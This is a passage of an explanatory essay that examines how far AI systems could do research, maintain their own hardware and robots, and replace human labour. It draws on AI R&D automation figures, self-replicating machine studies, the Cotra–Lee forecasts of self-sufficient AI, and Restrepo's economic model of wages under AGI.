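OpenAI also looked at how often people had to step in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents finished nearly half of these tasks without help, which would have seemed remarkable two years earlier. But the figure excludes tasks that failed or had unclear outcomes, and OpenAI used another AI agent to judge success.

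Anthropic published a different measure the same month, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. It rates the company's AI research on a scale from AL0 to AL5. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, which is roughly Popper's whole cycle, AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with nobody involved. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, but none of the work was at AL5.

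Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to estimate how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The sharp rise in Claude's share is probably more reliable than the exact percentage, though Anthropic may have started describing its tasks differently when it began asking who led each one.

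Neither company could let its people go home. Anthropic has found that its agents write code faster than people can check it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review is now what holds the work up, as Amdahl's law would predict. If machines speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

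If human review takes up a fifth of the time spent on research and machines speed up only the rest, research can't get more than five times faster, however fast the machines get.

Without reviewers, this limit would disappear, but the errors they catch would remain. Suppose a project has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. Without review, the chance of getting all 50 right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If a reviewer finds and fixes nine out of ten errors, the chance rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. The calculation is the same if the reviewer is a program, as long as it doesn't share the agent's blind spots. Eliminating errors therefore requires an independent reviewer, and many of these reviewers are currently people.

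### Choosing problems

Benchmarks provide little evidence about whether machines can choose research problems, because the designers choose the problems in advance. According to R&D World, Anthropic reports that its September model, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks for AI agents, compared with 24.7 per cent for the model before it. Even a perfect score would show only that the model could do research someone else had thought of.

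OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what its agents write. That fraction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the length of a text doesn't show how important it is. The decision to drop a project might take one sentence, while the code for the next project might take 100,000 lines.

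A better test is to compare choices directly, as Anthropic did for its report *When AI builds itself*. According to a summary on the news site gentic.news, the company took real research sessions and asked whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. Its best model beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The summary also says that people are still better at deciding which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. Choosing the next step is an easier version of the same skill, because somebody has already decided that the project is worth doing.

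There will always be more problems to choose from. Popper's favourite example was arithmetic. People invented the counting numbers, then discovered that some of them are prime. That discovery raised new questions, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Goldbach conjectured in 1742. A machine given the rules of arithmetic can find such questions itself, along with any number of useless ones, such as how many primes below a billion don't contain the digit 3.

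So a machine needs a way to tell good problems from bad ones. Popper thought that scientists do this by guessing which line of research is likely to make knowledge grow, and a machine could learn from records of which guesses turned out well. AI researchers have also tried giving programs a simple kind of curiosity. A program that is rewarded whenever its predictions are wrong may end up watching television static, because it can never predict the next frame. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for getting better at prediction instead. It then stops watching the static, because its predictions there don't improve. But it might still spend a very long time getting slightly better at predicting something unimportant, such as the shapes of clouds.

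Someone who thinks clouds are a poor use of a century has an aim that clouds don't serve. People get their aims from their genes and upbringing, and many doctoral students get their first problem from a supervisor. We normally say that the student is doing research, and that she chooses problems herself once she starts to turn some down. This counts against the objection that a machine never really chooses because its aims always come from the people who train and instruct it. That objection is also another claim about origin, and an instruction to look for interesting enzymes would still be on the disk after the biologists who wrote it had died.

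Many of the things people want from research, such as a cure for malaria, would be pointless without people. A machine with only such aims would have to stop or find others. Some new problems to study would come from its own upkeep, if it had any reason to keep going. The machines in the earlier example had to find out the melting point of lead because their seals kept failing. Other problems would come from its theories, as Goldbach's conjecture comes from arithmetic.

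I worry less about the supply of aims than about whether the machine could revise them sensibly, since it takes some judgement to see that "interesting" no longer means "interesting to biologists". No one has proved that only people have such judgement, but so far there is little evidence that machines do.

### Who does the experiments?

Mathematicians can eliminate errors without doing experiments, and programs such as Lean can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in a formal language. Most sciences also need experiments, and machines have been doing some of those for years.

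In 2009, Ross King and colleagues in Britain described a robot called Adam, which studied yeast. Some yeast enzymes had no known gene. Adam proposed 20 hypotheses about which genes encoded them, chose experiments to test the hypotheses, grew the yeast and analysed the results. King's team reported that 12 of the hypotheses held up. Adam went through most of Popper's cycle by itself, but only on the kind of problem its designers built it for.

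Machines can also be bad at eliminating their own errors. In 2023, a team at Berkeley reported that its automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues concluded that it hadn't made any new materials. The A-Lab identified its products from X-ray patterns, and they argued that its software had often mistaken a known compound with a disordered structure for a new one with an ordered structure. The robots had mixed and heated the powders well enough, but the laboratory lacked a critic who knew enough crystallography to check the software's identifications.

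Language models have made it easier to run the cycle on more than one kind of problem. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on an experiment in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots made the mixtures and sent back the results, and GPT-5 designed the next batch. The companies say they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making one protein by about 40 per cent. People had picked the goal, and cost is unusually easy to measure.

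Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a harder problem, designing proteins that stick to a chosen target. The company's scientists picked 15 targets, gave Claude an initial prompt, and report that it needed little help after that. More than 20 per cent of its designs worked in the laboratory, with success rates ranging from zero on some targets to as high as 90 per cent on others. Nobody could have told the successes from the failures without making the proteins, so eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* treats laboratory tests as what separates a real discovery from a convincing AI result.

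Standard tests like these suit robots because laboratories repeat them thousands of times. Much of biology isn't so repetitive. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says in the CNN report that a robot would have to do the "fiddly one-off experimental tasks" that a good student does almost instinctively, and that "we aren't really close". Some of the student's skill is tacit knowledge, like what the laser builders had to learn from one another.

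No law of nature seems to prevent a robot from doing those tasks, but for now people do them. People also do most of the work of supporting the robots. The robot Adam could start about a thousand experiments a day, but it needed a technician to bring fresh supplies and take away the waste.

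## Can machines maintain and rebuild what they run on?

Adam's technician depended on many other people, including those who made the plastic plates in which the robot grew its yeast and those who kept the electricity on. A society of machines that did all its own research would still stop when its parts wore out, unless it could also do these people's work. Mathematics can show that a machine could in principle rebuild itself, but most of the difficulty lies in practical problems that mathematics can't solve, such as where the machine would get its ball bearings.

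### A machine that copies itself

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) mentions two objections to the idea that a machine could copy itself. The intuitive one is that a machine can only build something simpler than itself, just as an assembly line makes cars but no number of cars could make an assembly line. The cleverer one is that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, but the description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

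The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this in 1948. In the published version of his lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951), he imagines a machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple part float in large numbers. The machine has four components:

- a constructor, A, which builds whatever a coded description tells it to build;
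- a copier, B, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, C, which operates the other two in the right order;
- a description of A, B and C.

Write D for A + B + C, and I(D) for the description of D. The machine copies itself in three steps:

1. The controller sets the constructor to work on I(D). This produces a second D, with no description inside it.
2. The controller sets the copier to work on I(D), which produces a second description.
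3. The controller puts the second description into the second D and releases it.

So one complete machine becomes two:

D + I(D) → [D + I(D)] + [D + I(D)]

The constructor follows the description, while the copier duplicates it without following it, as a photocopier would duplicate a recipe. The machine needs both, because without the copier its offspring would have no description and couldn't reproduce, and without the constructor it would produce a second description but no offspring. There is no endless regress, because I(D) describes the constructor, the copier and the controller but not itself. The offspring gets its description from the copier.

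Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading genes to make proteins and copying the DNA when they divide. Von Neumann compared his description to a gene five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA. He also noticed that a random change in the description would pass to the machine's descendants, like a mutation, and would usually be fatal. If the description includes an extra device, the machine builds that device each time it reproduces. For a society of computers, the device could be something useful, such as a solar panel.

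Von Neumann thought the assembly-line intuition, that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, was right about machines below a certain level of complexity. Above that level, he suggested, a machine can make its equals or its superiors. His own constructor can build anything that the parts allow. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a critic who calls this overkill, because a machine that only has to copy itself could be much less capable.

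Nothing in von Neumann's process requires a human being, so machines that reproduce without us are logically possible. Bacteria reproduce using ordinary chemicals, so the laws of nature permit self-reproduction too. But von Neumann assumed that his machine would have a supply of parts. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme case of a robot that finds other robots complete except for a fuse and "reproduces" by putting in the fuse. Von Neumann admitted a year later that by assuming a supply of parts he had thrown out half the problem, perhaps the more important half.

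### Closure

A real machine needs materials and other machines to make its parts. Engineers use the word *closure* for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a self-reproducing system can supply. Freitas and Zachary (1981) distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that made all its own parts and power but relied on engineers for instructions would have closure of matter and energy but not of information. A fully closed factory can still use sunlight and ore from outside, as long as it collects them itself.

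Closing one gap often opens others. A factory that can't make ball bearings needs a machine that grinds them, and the grinding machine has parts that the factory may not be able to make either. Suppose that making each kind of part requires, on average, m further kinds of part that weren't on the list before. A factory that starts with n kinds then needs

n(1 + m + m² + m³ + …) = n / (1 − m)

kinds in total, provided that m is less than 1. Starting from 1,000 kinds, the list ends at 2,000 if m is 0.5 and at 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends.

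Freitas and Zachary point out that industry produces the machines that make all our other machines, so the world economy as a whole already makes the machines it needs. But that economy includes billions of people, and Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

The RepRap, a 3D printer that engineers at the University of Bath released in 2008, prints about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owner buys the motors and electronics and assembles the printer.

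### The lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara tried to design a factory that would do much better. A rocket would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon. Robots would melt the soil into paving slabs, dig up more soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would extract useful elements. Other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them, under a canopy of solar cells. The group chose 100 tons partly because that was roughly the combined payload of four Apollo missions, and partly because some of the chemical equipment couldn't be made much smaller.

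After a year of setup, the factory was supposed to produce its own weight in new machinery every year. Ten doublings would turn 100 tons into more than 100,000 tons. This is why self-reproduction appealed to NASA, which would have had to launch only the first factory.

To estimate closure, the group calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each element it contained. The *extraction ratio* for an element is

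R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the factory's weight, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to extract, which the group took to be 0.93. Imagine a factory that is half iron and one-thousandth copper. Lunar soil is 13.2 per cent iron, so the factory must process about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of its own weight to get its iron. There are only 14 grams of copper in a ton of the soil, so getting the copper takes about 75 kg. If the factory stopped at 4 kg, it would lack less than a thousandth of its weight, but that would include nearly all its wiring.

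The results for whole factories followed the same pattern. A factory with the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s required nearly 3,000 kg of soil per kilogram for full closure. The group's own design used only 18 elements and required 45 kg. Both factories could reach more than 90 per cent closure with no more than 14 kg. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest as "vitamins".

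These percentages only count atoms. Having the right amounts of silicon, aluminium and oxygen doesn't show that the factory could make a computer chip from them. Freitas and Zachary also report figures of 90 to 96 per cent, but those come from studies of space factories that weren't meant to copy themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and very hard to make.

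High closure greatly reduces the freight a self-copying factory needs, but the factory still depends on the people who ship its imports. Suppose a 100-ton factory reached 96 per cent closure, so that each copy needed 4 tons of imports. Ten rounds of doubling would produce 1,023 copies and use 4,092 tons of imports, 4 per cent of the copies' total weight. But if the shipments stopped, the factory couldn't finish another copy once its stock ran out.

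The group concluded that full closure was achievable in principle but that a final design would need significant further research. NASA never built the lunar factory. In 1980, people still built robot arms by hand. As a first step, the group proposed a demonstration in which one robot would assemble another from ready-made circuit cards and limb sections, copy its software onto a diskette, put the diskette into the new robot and press the start button. They thought this would take about five years and cost $5 million to $50 million. The demonstration would still have relied on a store of finished parts, as von Neumann's machine did.

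Machines left on Earth would have some advantages over a seed on the Moon. They would already have mines, roads, power stations and plenty of scrap metal, so they wouldn't run out of material for many years. However, a shortage of labour might stop them within days.

### What AI runs on

In January 2026, Cotra defined *self-sufficient AI* in Planned Obsolescence as a population of AI systems, together with all the equipment behind it, including chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human being suddenly died. With something like today's technology, she writes, this might involve robots mining very pure quartz, making silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, putting up buildings to hold the chips and constructing new sources of power. The robots would also have to repair everything that broke in the meantime.

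Her definition is stricter than the continuation of intelligence requires, since a population of machines could store, understand and extend knowledge without growing. The difference matters less in practice because hardware wears out, so even a population that never grows needs new chips. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI systems, at about five to seven years. If 10 million of these chips last six years each, replacing them takes about 1.7 million new chips a year. Better software could do the same work with fewer chips, but Cotra expects these gains to run out eventually.

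These lifetimes are partly a business decision, since companies often retire chips that still work. Meta gave more direct evidence about failures in 2024, when it described training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, and GPU problems caused more than half of the stoppages. If each of those problems had destroyed a chip, about 10 per cent of the chips would fail in a year, and half would be gone in less than seven years. The true rate is lower, because some chips only needed a reset.

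Meta's engineers had to intervene substantially only three times, and software handled the rest. But restarting a job on spare chips doesn't repair the broken ones. Microsoft ran a more relevant test between 2018 and 2020, when it left 864 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Orkney. Nobody could repair them, and they failed at about one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Machines could plausibly keep computing for years without a technician if they had power and a good enclosure, but they would still depend on a stock of hardware that people had made.

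Chip plants are already highly automated. In the most advanced ones, overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and people seldom handle the wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, still has more than 80,000 employees. Many of them design processes or deal with customers, so the figure doesn't show how many people are needed to keep the machines running. Lee guesses that plants have automated most of the routine work and that the people are there because machines sometimes need fixing.

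The supply chain also extends far beyond the plants. The most advanced lithography machines each contain about 100,000 parts, and their Dutch maker, ASML, buys from around 5,000 suppliers. Chip makers grow their silicon crystals in crucibles of very pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene struck the town in September 2024, the mines stopped production, and crews had to restore power and clear the roads before production could resume. A robot workforce would need to handle this kind of recovery work as well as chip making.

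Cotra guesses that it now takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems. She would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count the people in it. Without that count, nobody can say how far the number is falling.

### Hands

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't much use. They disagree about the reason, which affects how soon the robots could improve. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI could make existing robot bodies useful quite suddenly.

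Lee thinks robots' bodies are also a long way behind ours, especially their hands. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move in many ways. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking up something fragile is hard because it takes just the right amount of force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that we don't have sensors that could record what a human hand feels, so there is little suitable data to train robots on.

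One reply is that robots needn't feel things as we do. Self-driving cars have cameras that are worse than the human eye, but they make up for this with radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A robot hand might similarly combine a pressure sensor with an infrared one. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable but clumsy robots could still do most jobs, although people might have to redesign the world's machines to have bigger knobs. That would work well for new machines but would be harder for the millions of old valves and fuse boxes that a society of machines would inherit from us.

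Touch and dexterity may turn out to be easier for machines than they look, as language did. But language models learned from a vast supply of text, and no comparable record of touch exists, so their progress doesn't show that touch and dexterity will be easier too.

### Repairs

Lee emphasizes durability even more. With food and sleep, a human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on one battery and need repairs after a few days. He says nobody will find a robot worth using if a motor in its elbow wears out every week.

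Figure, an American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, which is roughly eight months of work for a full-time employee. The company said the forearm, where it had packed motors and wiring into a small space, failed most often. This supports Lee's point about hands and joints, though engineers can fix a weak forearm in the next model. UBTech, a Chinese company, has shown a humanoid that changes its own battery.

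If people weren't there to mend the robots, other robots would have to do it. Suppose a robot runs for h hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes r hours of another robot's time. Suppose also that it takes m hours of robot labour to build a new robot, including all the mining and manufacturing, and that a robot lasts for L working hours. Then the share of all robot labour that goes into keeping up the robots themselves is

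r/h + m/L

and the robots die out if this is more than 1. With a breakdown every 100 hours, 10 hours per repair, 2,000 hours to build a robot and a life of 10,000 hours, upkeep takes 10 + 20 = 30 per cent of the labour. The other 70 per cent is free for power stations and chip plants. If the robots break down every 20 hours instead, upkeep takes 70 per cent. If they break down every 10 hours, repairs alone take all the labour there is.

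These numbers are invented, but they show why one can't judge a robot workforce by its size. For the same reason, a robot that is useful today could be useless to a society of machines. A factory owner only needs a robot to cost less than it earns, and his labour figures don't include the people who repair it.

Von Neumann raised a related problem when asked about errors. He said it is always possible to build a second machine that watches the first and perhaps corrects its faults, but then nothing checks the second machine. Adding a third and a fourth still leaves the last one unchecked. Two machines could check each other instead but, as with reviewing research, this works only if they don't tend to miss the same faults.

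### Enough robots

About 4.7 million industrial robots were at work in the world's factories at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Nearly all of them stay in one place and do a narrow range of tasks. Humanoids are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

If production doubled every year from there, the total number of robots built would reach about 27 million by the end of 2035 and pass 100 million in 2037, without subtracting those that wore out. Cotra thinks sustaining an AI population of reasonable size would take millions of robot bodies, so by her estimate this would be fast enough. Lee has in mind 100 million or a billion robots, and expects that reaching that number will take 10 to 20 years after someone has a prototype that can do what a person does.

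They also disagree about whether the doubling has begun. Lee accepts that once a product is good enough, its costs fall predictably as factories make more of it, as happened with solar panels. But he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough yet. If he is right, we would learn little from counting robots, just as we would have learned little about air travel from counting early flying machines that couldn't stay up.

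His caution comes from reporting on machines that seemed nearly ready. Six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long they would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

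Cotra thinks the AI industry will move faster than that. She argues in her newsletter that the industry is lightly regulated and culturally open to new technology, so she doubts that obstacles to adoption would last more than a couple of years once the machines were capable enough. The financial incentive is also large, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. This is a good reason to expect heavy investment in chip plants, but a weaker one to expect it in mines and repair crews, which mostly serve other customers.

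### The last one per cent

Even if a robot does 99 per cent of a job, a person may still be needed for the rest. Lee expects companies to keep using specialised robots, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, alongside a person who brings the parts and handles whatever the robot can't. Designers of automated factories have long planned for such workers. Freitas and Zachary report that a metalworking factory designed for a Japanese government study in the 1970s would have replaced a conventional plant of about 750 workers with a crew of ten, or 1.3 per cent of the original workforce.

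About 3.6 billion people have jobs. If machines could do 99 per cent of the world's work, the other 1 per cent would still be full-time work for about 36 million people. That figure overestimates what AI needs, because much of the workforce grows food, cares for patients or cuts hair, and a world of machines could do without that work. Still, 99 per cent automation is compatible with Cotra's guess that AI now depends on tens of millions of people.

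Location raises the number of people needed. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where the person who does the last 1 per cent of the work has to be at the mine. If 10,000 remote sites each need someone for an hour a day, the work adds up to 1,250 eight-hour jobs, but it takes 10,000 people if nobody can travel between sites. Lee also mentions telephone poles and the crawl spaces under houses, where people go to fix cables.

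Cotra asked Lee about a halfway stage, in which an AI system uses head-mounted cameras and earpieces to direct people with no special skills. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. Machines would then no longer depend on human expertise, although they would still need people for physical work. He doesn't think a thousand people would be enough and suggests tens of millions. He says that if only a thousand bodies were needed, machines could manage with robots that broke down every week.

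The jobs in the last 1 per cent could also disappear because machines would no longer need them done. After people died, nobody would need fibre cables in crawl spaces, and engineers could design new power plants so that robots could reach every bolt. Redesigning the work is probably easier than building a robot that can do everything a plumber does. But somebody has to do it in advance, and companies now design most equipment for people to repair.

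### A checklist

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI systems would need to survive in the physical world by themselves, a broader range than the chips and robots that most discussions of self-sufficiency concentrate on. Yamakawa drew up the list with help from ChatGPT and sorted it into five groups. The last column below, which isn't his, gives a rough idea of who does the work in 2026.

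| Group | Technologies | Who does the work now |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Self-repair, self-diagnosis, manufacturing, spare parts, robustness and security, physical protection, self-replication | Software finds many faults; people do most repairs and keep the factories running |
| Resources | Energy supply, energy efficiency, obtaining materials | Software helps to manage power; people build and repair the plants and mines |
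| Sensing | Recognising objects and situations, advanced sensors | Machines are good at seeing and hearing but poor at touch |
| Learning | Evolutionary computing, self-supervised learning, reinforcement learning, transfer learning | Machines learn, mostly in ways that people have set up |
| Communication | Networks, communication between agents, ethics for dealing with humans, ethics among machines, the ability to construct new ethics | Machines exchange messages easily; people make most of the rules |

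The first two groups depend most on people. Some items on the list seem unnecessary. Evolutionary computing is one of many ways to solve problems, and machines wouldn't need to know how to treat people if there weren't any. They would still need some rules among themselves, such as how to allocate scarce spare transformers.

Yamakawa also had language models rate how hard each technology would be to achieve with different amounts of human help, on a scale from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). In four of the five runs, the ratings broadly rose as human help decreased and were highest for machines alone in space. From these he concludes that full independence without human support would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology. The fifth run, which used Google's Gemini, reversed the order, with the lowest ratings for machines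 alone in space. An earlier Gemini run was one of the four that followed the main pattern.

Yamakawa suggests reasons why space might help, such as plentiful sunlight and a lack of regulations. But the model gave opposite answers in similar tests, so its answers are poor evidence, and he warns against putting much trust in the ratings. The list is more useful because readers can check each item against what machines do.

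### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work at the same time as software, and that AI systems will become much more intelligent. She also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which very capable AI systems might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves and could grow from common materials. This would avoid most of the supply chain from quartz mine to chip plant. Bacteria show that such machines are physically possible, but nobody has built one, and Cotra's argument relies on AI making discoveries that no one can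 yet describe.

Lee thinks biology may show how hard the problem is. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but we can't build one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A hand made of steel and plastic may never match one that heals itself. He thinks enough clever AI systems would probably find some solution, but that it might depend on a different kind of technology that could take decades to develop.

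These are the opinions of two well-informed people, and neither has a model of the whole supply chain. Lee's doubts about the next ten years seem better supported by the evidence about robots and repairs. His long timescale is less certain, because AI systems may speed up the engineering, and past delays with delivery robots are weak evidence of whether they will.

Both say what would change their minds. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robots made no progress over the next few years, or if automation wasn't taking over more of the AI supply chain. Lee would expect an earlier date if the number of humanoids rose quickly and they became cheap and easy to repair.

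Under Cotra's definition, AI is self-sufficient only if capable robots are already where they are needed. If companies had robots that could run a power station but still employed people to do it, AI wouldn't be self-sufficient, because without those people the power might fail before the robots arrived. She expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining people can be replaced. An electricity company could begin to test this by keeping everyone away from one of its solar farms for a year and recording what broke.

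## If people are not needed, are they still useful?

Suppose an electricity company kept everyone away from a solar farm for a year, and robots fixed everything that broke. The technicians would no longer be needed, but they could still be useful, because each panel a technician cleaned would free a robot to do something else. A worker is useful if things go better with her help, which is a much easier standard to meet than being someone the job can't go on without.

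Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what people's work would be worth if machines could do all of it. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale, and he starts from two premises:

1. For every kind of work, there is eventually some finite amount of computing power that can do what a person does.
2. The total supply of computing power, or *compute*, is finite at any time but grows without bound.

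Restrepo calls the know-how in the first premise *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. It covers physical work, since he assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job requires. It also covers a therapist's work. He thinks that enough compute could make up for the missing "human touch", though it might cost too much to be worth doing.

The first premise rests on the assumption that no kind of work requires people. Restrepo's results are about what a plumber would earn once machines can do the job. He offers no evidence about when they will be able to do it.

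### Bottlenecks

Some work matters more to growth than other work. Restrepo calls a kind of work a *bottleneck* if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. Work is *supplementary* if output can grow without limit while both of these stay bounded. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

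Restrepo proves that machines eventually do at least part of all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Lichtenberg (2026) reports this as a claim about most jobs in the Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*. Restrepo himself more cautiously calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will stay with people because machines have more important things to do.

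### From a product to a sum

An invented economy with 100 people and two kinds of work, calculation and repair, shows how the model works. Output is

Y = √(calculation × repair)

Repair and calculation are both bottlenecks here. If the amount of repair stayed fixed, for example, more calculation would still raise output, but an extra hour of repair would become more and more valuable.

At first, machines can calculate but can't repair anything. One unit of compute does one person's worth of calculation. With 10,000 units of compute and all 100 people doing repairs, output is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. Because the formula multiplies the two inputs, output without people would be zero.

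Then machines learn to do repairs, using four units of compute for one person's worth. Each person who does repairs now saves four units, so 100 people are worth 400 units and the economy has the equivalent of 10,400. The best plan is to put half into each kind of work. That gives 5,200 of calculation and 1,300 of repair, and output rises to 2,600. In general, once there is enough compute,

Y = (compute + 4 × people) / 4

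The product has become a sum. Without people, output would be 2,500, so they now add about 4 per cent.

Restrepo proves that this happens whatever the original formula, as long as doubling every input doubles output (economists call this *constant returns to scale*). If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

Y = A × (Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Here Q is total compute, A is the output from one unit of it, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), or "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to replace one person with skill s in the most computationally demanding work they can do. In the example, A is ¼ and CEU is 4. Supplementary work that machines don't do adds a separate term, but what people contribute through it is still worth less than the compute that could replace them.

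### Why comparative advantage doesn't save the job

David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century economist, showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each should concentrate on the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. The same reasoning seems to imply that machines should leave some essential work to people, however good the machines become.

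Restrepo replies that the economy would get more and more unbalanced, because data centres can add chips while the surgeon's hours are limited. Suppose the machines in the example left all repairs to people. If compute grew a hundredfold, to a million units, output would rise only tenfold, to 10,000. If machines did repairs too, output would be 250,100. Long before compute reached that level, an extra repair would be worth more than the calculation the machines would give up to do it.

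This is consistent with Ricardo's theory. As Restrepo points out, Ricardo's example requires only one of the two countries to specialise. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods. In the invented economy, comparative advantage still explains why all 100 people do repairs, since each person saves four units of compute by doing repairs and would save only one by calculating. But it doesn't keep machines out of repair work. With 10,000 units of compute, people do 100 of the 1,300 units of repair and machines do the other 1,200.

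### Wages and labour's share

In a competitive market, a worker earns what her work adds to output. A repairer saves four units of compute, each of which produces a quarter of a unit of output, so her wage is 1. The wage is positive because compute is scarce and has other uses. It stays at 1 as compute and output grow, so people's share of output tends to zero. They get 3.8 per cent when there are 10,000 units of compute and 0.04 per cent when there are a million.

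Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what people used to produce. If they would produce more there than they earn under AGI, moving them would increase total output, which is impossible if the economy is already efficient. In the example, without computers, 50 people would calculate, 50 would do repairs, and each would earn 0.5, half the wage under AGI.

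But the economy of 2026 already has plenty of computers. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. The example shows why. When machines could calculate but not repair, repairers were scarce and earned 5 each, which together made up half of all output. When machines learned to do repairs, output more than doubled, but wages fell from 5 to 1. Restrepo expects sudden drops like this if AI capabilities limit automation. If the supply of compute is the limit, he expects a gradual adjustment in which total wages keep rising.

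A falling labour share is a poor guide to wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that lowered the share could raise wages. But a positive wage may not be enough to live on. Restrepo concedes that his argument about the zone without AI fails if people there compete with machines for something else in fixed supply, such as land. He thinks AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people own these anyway, but most people own little of either.

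### How small could the share get?

Let C be the compute it would take to replace everyone. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of output can't be more than

C / (Q + C)

He uses estimates of the brain's computing power to roughly estimate C. His lowest figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, or 8 × 10²⁴ for 8 billion people. He puts all of today's computers at about 10²¹, based on an estimate from 2023. With these figures, the formula limits labour's share to 99.99 per cent, which is hardly a limit. The formula also applies only after AGI arrives, so it doesn't limit labour's share today.

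With Restrepo's highest figure for the brain, 10¹⁸, and his long-run figure for computers, 10⁵⁴, C is 8 × 10²⁷ and labour's share can't exceed 8 × 10⁻²⁷. (Fortune's article gives 10¹⁸ as the power of all human brains combined, but Restrepo means one brain.) The 10⁵⁴ is very speculative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of Restrepo's sources for future compute, once estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could reach about 10⁴², so 10⁵⁴ would take something like a trillion planets, though one would be enough to make labour's share negligible.

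Much less compute would also make a difference. The limit falls to a half when Q equals C. That takes about 13 doublings from 10²¹ with the low figure for the brain and 23 with the high one. These numbers are rough, partly because a brain's computing power isn't the amount needed to replace a worker. A pocket calculator does sums with far less computing power than a brain, and a robot plumber might need far more.

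### Machines that do science

Restrepo then adds scientific work, which doesn't produce output directly but raises the level of technology, Z. Technology grows at the rate

Z^(−β) × G

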